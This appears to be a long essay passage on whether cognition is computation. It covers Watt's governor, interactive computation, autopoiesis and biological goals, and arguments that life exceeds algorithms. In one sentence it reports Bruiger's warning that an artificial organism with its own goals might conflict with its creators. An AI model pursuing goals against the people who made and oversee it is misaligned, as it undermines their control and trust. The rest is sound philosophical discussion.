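d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

The left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the rotation, where n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is the inward pull of gravity, g, on arms of length l. The third is friction at the hinges, with strength r. Without friction, the arms would overshoot and keep swinging.

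Once the arms are still, the acceleration and friction terms are zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 55 degrees when it makes 72.

The equation treats the engine's speed as given, but the speed depends on the throttle, which depends on the arms. Wheeler's *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (1993), a sympathetic account of an earlier version of the argument, calls this relation dynamical coupling. At every moment, the state of each system fixes how the other is changing.

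Van Gelder contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that would follow these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If not, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, and calculate the throttle adjustment that would produce it.
4. Adjust the throttle and return to step 1.

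A governor that worked by input, process and output would need a speedometer, a pressure gauge, calculating devices, something to move the valve and an executive to keep everything in order. The parts would pass one another symbols that stand for speed or pressure. In van Gelder's view, Watt's governor has no such symbols and no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting. Its arms move continuously and adjust the valve as they move.

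He thought cognition might resemble Watt's device more closely, because people also interact continuously with surroundings that change while they act. Scott Kelso's work on finger movements is a better example than the steam engine. People can wag their two index fingers slowly either in step or in opposition. As they speed up, the opposed pattern becomes unstable, and eventually only the in-step pattern is left. If they then slow down, the opposed pattern becomes possible again only at a somewhat lower speed than the one at which it collapsed. Kelso found that a simple differential equation for one quantity, the fingers' relative position in their cycles, predicts these effects without a list of instructions to the muscles.

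### What the governor leaves standing

Van Gelder's conclusion depends on a narrow use of "computation". *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* (Eliasmith, 1997) objects that van Gelder applied the word only to manipulating symbols, whereas researchers who model the mind with neural networks also call their models computational. Even the researchers who developed van Gelder's main psychological example, a model of how motivation affects choice, said that the brain carries out the model's computations.

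Eliasmith also denied that the governor could do for dynamical theories what the Turing machine does for computational ones. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, provably equivalent to other machines of its class. The governor is a physical device, and there is no formal test of whether the mind is "relevantly similar" to it. Eliasmith's third complaint was that van Gelder was inconsistent. Van Gelder had written that representation, computation and step-by-step operation normally occur together, but he then allowed representations into dynamical models because theories of language and memory seem to need them.

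The claim that the governor itself lacks representations is also open to doubt. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel argues that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. In his analysis, a representation carries information about something for a user, which here is the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve could use.

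Van Gelder had anticipated part of this, replying that the angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily, and that the governor matters most when it is not. He added that the arms also control the speed they supposedly represent, and that this two-way relation is too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or wrong, and can influence what it represents.

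The figures for the 30-centimetre arms support Bechtel on the first point. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 60 turns a minute to 72, the arms stay near 34 degrees for a moment, so the valve is still set for the slower speed. Saying that the arms misrepresent the speed explains why the valve is in the wrong position. One could also explain this in terms of forces and friction, though, so the word "represent" is useful here but perhaps not necessary. François Tonneau suspects that van Gelder and Bechtel mean different things by the word.

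The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought that the dynamical and computational accounts were each incomplete. In a 1998 reply to van Gelder, she compared the dispute with one in biology between those who explain organisms by natural selection and those who emphasise the structures that selection has to work with. Dynamical models explain how a system changes, such as how a robot keeps its balance or how someone moves from hesitation to a decision. But the decision models assume attention and preference without explaining what they consist of. Computational models describe the structure of concepts and beliefs but usually can't explain what makes them change.

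Mitchell proposed studying how information processing arises in systems that nobody has programmed step by step. Her group had used simulated evolution on rows of simple cells, each able to respond only to its neighbours. In one task, the cells had to work out together whether more of them had started black or white. In the successful rows, moving boundaries between patterns carried information across the row and combined it where they met.

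A later experiment shows how the two descriptions can fit the same system. In 2007, Randall Beer and two co-workers analysed simulated creatures that had to open their mouths for edible food and keep them closed for inedible food. A smell signalled which kind was coming, but the meaning of the smells could reverse without warning. Simulated evolution tuned the creatures' neural networks, whose activity followed differential equations like the governor's. The simplest successful networks had three neurons. After each smell or taste, the neurons' activity fell into one of a few distinct regions. By treating these regions as states, the researchers could describe the network as a finite-state machine with two cycles, one for each meaning of the smells. Bad food moved the network from one cycle to the other.

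The researchers warned that their machine only summarised the network's normal operation. Still, they found the states by observing where the network's activity clustered, whereas Putnam assigned labels to his rock at will. A smoothly changing system can therefore have a computational structure worth describing, so the governor's smoothness does not show that minds have no such structure.

### Computing a loop

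The feedback heater is itself easy to program. The program reads the temperature, subtracts it from 20, adds half the difference, waits and repeats. Each round has an input, a process and an output. The loop objection refutes the view that all of behaviour is one such round, but not the view that behaviour is many rounds, each starting from the results of the last.

A governor changes smoothly rather than in steps, but this difference matters less than it seems. The cybernetician Ross Ashby, quoted in Berrisford's *More on dynamics*, held that treating change in finite steps "loses nothing", since one can make the steps smaller until the trend is clear. A computer can calculate the arms' motion this way to whatever accuracy an engineer needs. Simulating the arms doesn't show that they compute, but it does mean a computer could replace the governor.

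Dynamical theorists are right that a device controlling a room's temperature has to be quick enough, whatever "computation" means. Consider a device that can heat or cool, and that at every step changes the temperature by the full difference between its reading and the target. With up-to-date readings, it takes the room from 12 degrees to 20 in one step and keeps it there. If each reading is one step old, the same rule produces 12, 20, 28, 28, 20, 12, 12 and so on indefinitely, even though the arithmetic is correct every time. A description of the function the device computes leaves out this delay, which determines whether the device works.

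### Interactive computation

The computer scientist Peter Wegner believed that the loop changes the theory of computation. He argued in *Why Interaction Is More Powerful than Algorithms* (1997) that Turing machines, as usually defined, do not interact with the world while they run. All the input is on the tape at the start, and the output is what the tape holds when the machine stops. An airline's booking system does not stop and deliver a final answer, and it never has its whole input, because passengers choose what to ask for after seeing which seats are left.

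Wegner and Dina Goldin later described the persistent Turing machine, which fits such cases better. It takes an input, computes an output and waits for the next input, but it keeps the contents of a working tape between rounds, so the same input can produce different outputs. A heater that adjusts for its accumulated errors works this way, since it may respond more strongly to a reading of 18 degrees after an hour in a draught than it did at first.

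Wegner's critics replied that interactive machines can compute nothing that an ordinary Turing machine cannot. Each round is an ordinary computation, and anyone who had the full list of inputs could give it to an ordinary machine and get the same outputs. Turing's 1936 paper mentioned "choice machines", which pause until an outside operator makes a choice, although he then put them aside. An interactive machine can print a sequence that no closed machine could generate, for example by recording endless coin tosses, but the sequence then comes from the coin rather than from the machine's computation.

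Wegner's defenders can say that the full list of inputs doesn't exist until the interaction is over, because the passengers' next requests depend on the system's last answers. A designer could instead try to prepare for every possibility. If a thermometer can show 30 different readings, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten readings, and a complete plan would need a response to each. Such a plan would be a policy rather than a schedule like the one that failed in the draught.

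Interaction adds no new kind of step to computation, but it changes what one has to specify. A single mapping from inputs to outputs is enough to specify a calculator. Specifying a driver or a booking system requires a policy, the speed at which it runs and some account of how the surroundings respond. Formal theories of agents, in which an agent exchanges actions and observations with an environment, start from the same requirement.

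The simple heater's policy could be a table that pairs 12 degrees with 4 degrees of heating, 16 with 2, 18 with 1 and 20 with none. A reader could tell from the table that the heater corrects towards 20 degrees, but not whether that temperature matters to the heater or only to the people in the room.

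## Where do a living thing's goals come from?

If a heater fails to keep a room at 20 degrees, the people in the room get cold but the heater is no worse off. A mouse that fails to keep its body warm dies. One tradition in biology and philosophy holds that the mouse has goals of its own because it must keep itself alive, while the heater has only the goals people give it.

Biologists are tempted to talk of goals even in single cells. In the late 1950s, David Rogers of Vanderbilt University filmed a neutrophil, a kind of immune cell, crawling among red blood cells after a bacterium that kept changing direction. The neutrophil eventually caught and engulfed it. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) used the film to introduce a report on biological agency. Such agency seems to be a general feature of living things, but there is no widely accepted theory of it.

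### From self-production to need

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. A car factory makes cars but buys its walls and machines, whereas a cell's chemical reactions make both the enzymes that speed them up and the membrane around them. Without the membrane, the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop. The membrane also separates the cell from its surroundings, so the boundary between them doesn't depend on an observer.

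Maturana and Varela at first wrote that living systems, including cells, were purposeless and that purposes were part of an observer's description of them. Varela later changed his mind. *Living systems* compares Maturana's approach on this point with the "enactive" approach, which grew out of Varela's work and explains minds by the activity of organisms in their surroundings.

Unlike a stone, a cell has to keep taking in matter and energy to replace molecules that break down. It is always at risk of ceasing to exist, which these theorists call precariousness. Because a cell has to act in order to exist, the philosopher Hans Jonas concluded that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". Sugar is food for the cell, and not just a molecule, because the cell would stop without it.

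Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, linked this idea to autopoiesis. They argued that purpose in organisms is a real biological feature, closely connected to the process by which an organism establishes its own identity. They observed that people since Immanuel Kant had usually treated purpose as something the observer adds.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, found a gap in the argument. Self-production, or autopoiesis, is all or nothing, so it can't explain why anything is better or worse for a cell while it is alive. Suppose a cell needs 10 units of stored sugar to keep its reactions going. One cell has 40 units, and another has 12 and is losing one a minute. Both are producing themselves, so by the standard of autopoiesis alone they are doing equally well, right up until the second one dies.

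Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, the capacity to detect a drift towards the limit of survival and act against it. If the second cell responds to falling sugar by moving in search of more, it treats the fall as something to correct. An action then has recognisable phases: the cell senses a harmful trend, starts a response, reverses the trend and stops responding. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later ideas of this kind as extensions of the original theory and perhaps departures from it.

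A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax and draws in oxygen, and it goes out if either supply fails, yet hardly anyone thinks a draught is bad for the flame. The theory can exclude flames because they do not build a boundary or correct a decline, but a sceptic can fairly ask why those two abilities should turn what a system needs to continue into a goal. A cell must find sugar to survive, but it does not follow that it ought to survive. Barrett complains that the enactive argument leaves it unclear whether genuine purpose has returned to biology or we just have a more sophisticated explanation of its appearance.

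The weaker version of this argument is more convincing. An adaptive cell adjusts itself towards certain conditions, and if it fails, it stops existing. That is a reason to say that the standard belongs to the cell, and that the cell can succeed or fail without an observer to judge it. Weber and Varela went further and described the organism as a centre of concern with an interior perspective, but precariousness and regulation do not establish that a cell is concerned about anything.

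### Three conditions of agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a test in *Defining Agency* (2009). They were dissatisfied with definitions that counted anything with sensors and effectors as an agent, and they set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively changes how it and its surroundings affect each other.
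- Normativity: it does so according to a goal or norm that comes from its own organisation.

A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor does not serve any of her norms, so it is not an action. A kitten warming up against its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting.

Asymmetry was the hardest condition to define. It can't just be a matter of supplying the energy, because a gliding bird steers with slight movements while the wind does most of the work. Measuring which side has more influence doesn't work well either. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the idea of modulation. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of its environment:

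dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. Q is the set of conditions that govern their interaction, such as whether there is ground under the diver's feet. In the third equation, the agent's state changes some of those conditions, p, during a limited period T. The diver, for example, pushes off the ground and then falls under gravity.

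The conditions give these results for a bacterium and two familiar machines:

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient | Yes: it makes its own parts and membrane | Yes: it changes how its flagella turn | Yes: sugar sustains the processes that make it up |
| Thermostat | No: people decide which parts belong to it | Only loosely: it switches the heating on and off | No: the owner picks the temperature, and missing it does the thermostat no harm |
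| Chess program | No: people decide what counts as one program | Only loosely: its moves change the position | No: people defined winning, and losing does the program no harm |

Both machines can alter their interaction with something else, so the individuality and normativity conditions are the main grounds for excluding them. Barandiaran and colleagues defend the individuality condition with an argument taken from Jonas. People give an artefact its identity by remembering and using it as one thing. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off in this way, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. The argument shows that some things must mark themselves off, but not that an artefact never could.

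*E. coli* swims straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it cannot detect its own movement through space, only a series of stronger and weaker intensities. "Up the gradient" is therefore our description, even if the need for sugar is the bacterium's own. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, because its receptors respond to the chemical and not to its nutritional value. What it tracks can therefore differ from what it needs, although Barandiaran and colleagues chose an example in which swimming depends on metabolism.

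### Goals from natural selection

Many philosophers trace biological purposes to evolutionary history. On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped ancestors with hearts to leave descendants. The organisational account, which grew out of the ideas about self-production, explains function by how the organism works now. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because the rest of the body depends on its pumping and in turn sustains the heart.

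The two accounts usually agree, but they would disagree about a self-producing, adaptive cell that chemists built from scratch. On the organisational account the cell would have needs straight away, whereas on the selected-effects account its parts would have no functions, because it has no ancestors. Pacific salmon, which swim upstream, spawn and die, are an awkward case for the organisational account because the journey does nothing to maintain the fish. The selected-effects account explains the journey easily, because salmon that made it left more offspring.

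A function is not always a goal, though. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that we can ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what the antlers' goal is. Even a behaviour's function and goal may differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day, and experiments with lamps can show that they are moving to stay at a constant light level. But natural selection probably favoured this behaviour for a benefit linked to light level, such as avoiding predators.

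Okasha examines three contexts in which biologists attribute goals, and he reaches a different verdict on each. One is the mid-20th-century debate about processes as different as a tadpole's growth and a salmon's return to its stream. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that an evolved, mainly genetic program guided all such processes and encoded their endpoints. Okasha objects that genes respond to their surroundings too much to be a fixed set of instructions. The philosopher Ernest Nagel identified goal-directed systems by their behaviour, looking for those that reach the same endpoint by different routes and despite disturbances. But the same behaviour is consistent with many different goals, and this approach is hard to apply to a salmon whose home stream has dried up. Okasha thinks these processes form a real category only if they share something internal, most plausibly a state that represents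 the endpoint. Otherwise, people may have grouped them together because they all look a little like deliberate action.

In studies of animal behaviour, a goal is something that the animal mentally represents. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's test uses a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Experimenters make the food unattractive to the rat and then see whether it still presses. A rat that keeps pressing is acting out of habit, while one that stops is sensitive to whether the food is still a goal. Okasha accepts that some animals probably have goals in this sense. However, behaviour can look planned when it isn't. *Portia* spiders seem to plan the long detours they take to reach prey, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in view.

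Evolutionary biologists also write as if organisms were agents trying to reproduce. For example, they say a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha does not think the bee wants anything, but he defends the practice because an organism's traits mostly serve one overall end, its evolutionary fitness. The practice misleads when traits don't serve that end. For example, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it, which helps the fluke but not the ant.

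The organisational account gives us a reason to deny that the climb is the ant's own goal. The climb is reliable and has an endpoint, but it doesn't help to sustain the ant. The account is less helpful with the salmon, or with any ordinary movement that could serve survival in several ways. Knowing that an animal must stay alive doesn't tell us whether it is crossing a field for food, shade or company.

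Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, distinguish kinds of goal-directedness by how far a system can model the past and future. Some self-organising systems, such as the weather, only respond to present conditions. Others, such as people, can infer what would follow from actions they have not taken, and only these have goals in the full sense. This criterion fits a rat choosing a route better than it fits a bacterium. Because it concerns planning, it gives no obvious reason to think that goals require metabolism.

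### Goals from habits

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to connect the goal of staying alive with specific goals such as crossing a field. They begin with habits, which sustain themselves. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it, and people often arrange their surroundings to suit it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a self, but a large web of habits that depend on one another amounts to an identity, which an action can help or harm as food or poison helps or harms a cell.

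They describe a goal as a temporary attractor in this web. An attractor is a state towards which a system tends, as a marble tends towards the bottom of a bowl. A goal in their sense shapes behaviour for a while and disappears once the agent has satisfied it. Goals can't be ordinary attractors, because then any state an agent ended up in would count as its goal. The agent could never fail, and death would count as the main goal of life because every life ends in it. Goals are also nested. Someone who wants ginger ale at a party may try the fridge, then a shop, then a café. If none of them has any, she may settle for another drink, because the ginger ale was a means to something else.

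Behaviour is purposeful in their sense only if it begins in relation to a goal, adjusts to disturbances or obstacles on the way, and ends in a way that reflects success or failure. The agent moves on if it succeeds, and otherwise adjusts its method, tries another, or gives up and turns to something related, whereas a washing machine stuck in its cycle does none of these.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget found in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often searches at A. Following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between a memory built up by the infant's movements, which favours A, and a short-term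 memory of the toy, which favours B. They see the error as a failure to coordinate the parts of one goal-directed action.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Infants are more likely to make the error after more searches at A, and they do much better if they stand for the B trials instead of sitting, which would be odd if they simply had a false belief about the toy. They also look more at the people around them right after a wrong search, as if the result had surprised them. But the case illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Experimenters usually restart the trial after a mistake, so little published evidence shows what infants do next, and Barandiaran and Rama rely on psychologists' informal reports that some go directly to B. Their evidence that infants find ways around obstacles comes from other tasks, such as crawling on slopes. A theorist who thinks infants represent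 the toy as a goal could accept most of these findings.

### Do only organisms have goals of their own?

Intrinsic goals arise from a system's own organisation, whereas a designer or user assigns a thermostat its goal. Even if the argument from self-production shows that every organism has intrinsic goals, it does not show that only organisms have them. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Their definition requires a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation, and the network must regulate its interaction with its surroundings in a way that helps to sustain it. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, likewise traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, which are very simple cell-like systems, up to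 human autonomy.

Where a goal came from matters less than what it now does in the system that has it, so machines shouldn't be excluded just because someone else chose their goals. That rule would also exclude a child who takes up the violin because her parents insisted and later cares about it more than they do. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a norm may come from society, provided that the individual takes it on and that success or failure has some effect on her.

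Many human goals also have little to do with survival, and some oppose it. People collect stamps, and hunger strikers risk death for a cause. If stamp collecting counts as self-maintenance because it might keep the collector calm and so help keep her alive, any activity could count, and the theory explains nothing. The account based on habits explains the hunger striker better, because she may be preserving her identity as a campaigner even as she harms her body. But then the goal is hers because of how it fits with her other commitments, not because it serves her metabolism. A human being may need a living body to have such commitments, but whether anything else could support them is a separate question.

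Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, takes the stricter view that an AI that is not an artificial organism has only its creators' intelligence and goals. The claim about goals is more plausible than the claim about intelligence, since a chess program can find moves that none of its creators could have found. Bruiger also distinguishes a machine that repairs itself from an organism, whose individual cells also produce and repair themselves. He accepts that an artificial organism would have its own goals, and warns that these might conflict with its creators'.

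A robot lawnmower that returns to its dock when its battery is low lacks the circular dependence that the theory requires. Charging keeps the mower working, but its operation doesn't make or preserve its parts. This is true even though the mower seems to satisfy a need and could be said to detect and correct a harmful trend, as Di Paolo's adaptive cell does. A mower with a flat battery can sit in a shed for a year and start again, while a cell that runs out of energy usually breaks down for good.

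The contrast is not perfectly sharp. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism, and people freeze human embryos and later revive them. A machine could also become more like a cell in stages, first finding its own fuel, then replacing worn parts, then making the parts and the tools for making them. If its continued existence depended on this work, and it adjusted its behaviour when the work went badly, it would be an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, whatever it was made of. Excluding every possible machine would require a further argument, such as the claim that no algorithm could reproduce the organisation of a living cell.

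## Can living cognition do what no algorithm can?

Some biologists and philosophers hold that even a bacterium picks out what matters to it, and that no algorithm can fully do this. If they are right, cognition is not computation, and the reason is how living things make and maintain themselves. Opponents reply that life is itself a kind of computation, or that machines have already learned to pick out what matters.

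### The argument from relevance

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a detailed case against computation. "Relevance realization" is their name for the process of picking out what matters in a situation. Their argument has six steps:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined.
2. Before an organism can solve a problem by following rules, it must settle what is relevant.
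3. No formal procedure can settle this completely.
4. Organisms do settle what is relevant.
5. So the process by which they do it is not an algorithm.
6. Agency and cognition rest on that process, so at heart they are not computational.

The contrast between large and small worlds comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world because, although it has an astronomical number of possible games, the rules fix which moves are legal in any position. Someone deciding whether to move to another city faces a large world, because they can't list in advance everything that might matter. The rent matters, but so might a sister's health or the smell of a factory.

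The second and third premises build on a difficulty in AI that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted machines to reason in logic about the effects of actions. If a robot moves a cup, it cannot infer from logic alone that the walls stay the same colour. A robot with 20 possible actions and 100 facts to track might need up to 2,000 statements, nearly all of them to specify that an action does not change a fact. Logicians have since found more compact methods, such as a general rule that facts persist unless an action is listed as changing them.

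In 1984 Dennett used a story about a robot to illustrate a wider problem. The robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

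Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why no algorithm can escape this problem. There are endless ways to divide a large world into features, so nobody can list all the features that might matter. The features that matter in different situations have nothing in common, so no general test can identify them. If we treat choosing what to consider as another search problem, that search needs its own limits, and so on without end. Rules of thumb let a limited creature ignore most of its surroundings, but it must first recognise which rule suits the situation. An algorithm could have several ways of framing a problem and rules for choosing between them, but Jaeger and colleagues regard those frames and rules together as one larger frame.

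They also connect relevance with goals. Something is relevant to an organism if it helps or hinders what the organism is trying to do. In their view, only a thing that has to keep itself alive is really trying to do anything. An algorithm has only the goals that people give it, so the problem of relevance never arises for it.

### Where the argument is weak

The third premise rules out only algorithms that settle relevance completely, and organisms don't do that either. Moths circle lamps, for example, and drivers miss road signs. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that an organism's choices only have to be good enough. So the fourth premise is false if it means that organisms settle relevance completely. If it means that they settle it well enough, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the third premise doesn't rule out an algorithm that does the same.

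Their comparison with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems has the same weakness. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and machine-checkable rules cannot prove some true statements. His proof doesn't show that mathematicians can do better.

Organisms face the regress too, and it has to stop somewhere. In a bacterium, it stops at receptors that natural selection has tuned to sugar and other chemicals. Jaeger and colleagues call the bacterium's response an evolved automatism and count it as basic relevance realization. Yet a programmer could write the core of this response as a short rule: tumble less often when the sugar concentration is rising. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that the rule leaves out the evolution that produced it and the new habits that the bacterium's descendants may acquire. But then the non-computational process takes place over many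 generations, which gives little reason to deny that a single bacterium computes.

Jaeger and colleagues also offer a positive account, in which organisms play competing strategies against one another, such as exploring new places and exploiting familiar ones. Engineers routinely program such trade-offs, and Jaeger and colleagues accept that earlier versions of the idea were algorithmic. But they add that an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it continually create one another. For example, blue tits in Britain learned to peck through the foil tops of milk bottles, which turned doorsteps into feeding places. No biologist could have listed this among the birds' opportunities before there were milk bottles.

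The example is a good reason to doubt that anyone can list in advance everything evolution might produce, but a weaker reason to doubt that a blue tit's brain computes. A program that learns from its surroundings may also do things its author could not have listed.

### Rosen's circle

An older argument concerns how a cell makes itself. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen began developing it in the late 1950s, and its best-known version is in his 1991 book *Life Itself*. He used two of Aristotle's kinds of cause, material and efficient. The material cause of a loaf is the flour, and its efficient cause is the baker. Unlike a loaf, a cell makes some of its own efficient causes, namely its enzymes.

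Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, present Rosen's scheme as three equations:

B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

A is the material and energy that the cell takes in. Metabolism, f, turns A into B, the cell's network of chemical products. Enzymes wear out, so something must renew f, and Rosen called this repair, Φ. But then something must renew Φ, and something else must renew that. Rosen stopped the regress by having B, which the cell already makes, renew Φ. The system then produces all its own efficient causes, which Rosen called closure to efficient causation. He considered it the defining property of life and argued that no computable model could have it.

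In 2003, Juan Carlos Letelier and co-workers argued that autopoietic systems, which continuously produce their own parts and boundary, are a subset of Rosen's systems and therefore not computable either. If so, the programs computer scientists had written over the previous 30 years to simulate autopoiesis were not simulating autopoiesis.

Mossio and colleagues replied using the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s. It can express everything that a Turing machine can compute. Rosen's equations look illegitimate at first because B is a result in the first, an input in the second and a function in the third. In the lambda calculus, any expression can play all three roles. Substituting the equations into one another gives a single circular definition:

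f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

The lambda calculus has a standard tool for circular definitions, an operator called Y. For any expression M, YM equals M(YM). If M is the function that turns f into the right-hand side above, then YM is a solution for f.

We can also check a very small solution by hand, using these rules:

- f returns whatever it receives.
- A and B are the same rule, which takes anything, x, and returns the new rule "always give x".
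- Φ is the rule "always give f".

Then f(A) is A, which equals B. Φ(B) is f, because Φ always gives f. And B(f) is the rule "always give f", which is Φ. All three equations hold, and a few lines of code could implement them. Nobody would call this system alive, so the equations alone cannot put living things beyond computation.

Rosen's defenders can say that running the code doesn't build anything, and Mossio and colleagues partly agree. Rosen held that a model must have the same arrangement of efficient causes as the living thing, while a simulation need not. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, its reading head, and no computer makes its own reading head. In that sense, Mossio and colleagues accept that life is not computable. They claim only that a program can simulate closure, using structures within the program that produce and maintain one another. They also suspect that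 closure may not capture everything important about life, and that a richer definition might be harder to compute.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that the lambda calculus can simulate Rosen's system and agree that computability is not the real issue. They think the simulation misses what the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr calls the starting problem. A cell's working parts make one another, so none can start working unless all of them are already there. Symbols on a page don't have this problem, but living cells rarely face it either, because each inherits a working set of parts from its parent. The starting problem is a serious puzzle about the origin of life, but it has little bearing on whether a brain computes.

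Even people who share Rosen's general outlook have doubts about his proof. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) says that nobody disputes that organisms are closed in the sense that they make their own catalysts, but that the logic Rosen used to achieve this closure has caused confusion. *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (Korbak, 2023) points out that the proof treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. Enactivists, who explain minds by the activity of living bodies, reject both assumptions, so they can't rely on the proof.

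### Is goal-directed behaviour computable?

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) argue in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that goal-directed behaviour is computable, even in complex animals. A living thing must respond consistently to its surroundings or it will fall apart, and they argue that an algorithm can describe any consistent route from one state to the next. They do not claim that the animal is running such an algorithm.

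Bittorio is a ring of simple simulated cells that Francisco Varela used to illustrate autonomy. It changes from one stable pattern to another depending on whether it meets an odd or an even sequence of disturbances. Varela and his co-authors described it as picking out what is significant in its surroundings. Yet Bittorio follows a simple rule, so descriptions of this kind can be true of something purely algorithmic.

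Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are less sure about agency, by which they mean really making a decision. Jaeger and colleagues credit bacteria with agency, but under this stricter definition it requires a mind. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands argue that if each state follows from the last by rule, an agent cannot decide anything. They conjecture that living things exploit some physical process that no algorithm captures, perhaps one involving randomness like that of radioactive decay. Its influence would have to be small, since too much disruption would destroy the order life depends on. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that undecidability, the mathematical kind of uncomputability, exists in nature.

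Their most concrete evidence comes from robots. Garvie and colleagues used simulated evolution to design controllers directly on a chip of adjustable transistors, and the controllers guided robots by sight. When the researchers moved a circuit to another chip, or even to another part of the same chip, it worked much less well, because it had come to depend on physical peculiarities of the particular piece of silicon on which it evolved. Algorithmic versions based on a detailed analysis of the circuits did not reproduce the behaviour.

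This is good evidence that we can lose something important when we ignore what a system is made of. It doesn't show that the chip did anything uncomputable, because a more detailed simulation of its physics might have worked.

Randomness doesn't help much with agency either. If a decaying atom makes a woman choose tea instead of coffee, the choice is no more hers than if her tastes had caused it. Many philosophers think a decision is a person's own when it comes from her beliefs and desires in the right way. An algorithm could describe how that happens.

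### Life as computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in his book *What Is Intelligence?* that life is computational. He draws on John von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s that a machine that copies itself would need a coded description of itself, a part that builds whatever the description specifies, and a part that copies the description for the offspring. Biologists later found all three in cells, where DNA is the description and other molecules read and copy it.

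In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated whether self-copying programs could arise without anyone writing one. Their main experiment began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language had ten commands, for moving along the string, changing a byte, copying a byte elsewhere and repeating a series of steps. Only ten of a byte's 256 possible values were commands, so a random program contained two or three on average. The computer repeatedly joined two randomly chosen programs end to end, ran the combined string and cut it in half. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, because the commands and the data were in the same string.

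The researchers did not reward programs for copying themselves or for anything else. Even so, in about 40 per cent of runs, the soup changed abruptly within 16,000 rounds as self-copying programs spread through it, and more complex behaviour followed. Self-copying programs could arise even without random mutations, because programs changed one another when they interacted. They also arose in several other languages, though not in a minimal one called SUBLEQ.

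The newer experiment had precedents. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that Thomas Ray started his Tierra system with a self-copying program he had written, and its descendants evolved into parasites and partners. John Koza, by contrast, found that a random search could produce self-copying programs. Luck may matter in the newer experiment too. *BFF* (2026), a later paper on the same system, credits a colleague with raising the question of how quickly self-replicators arise by chance.

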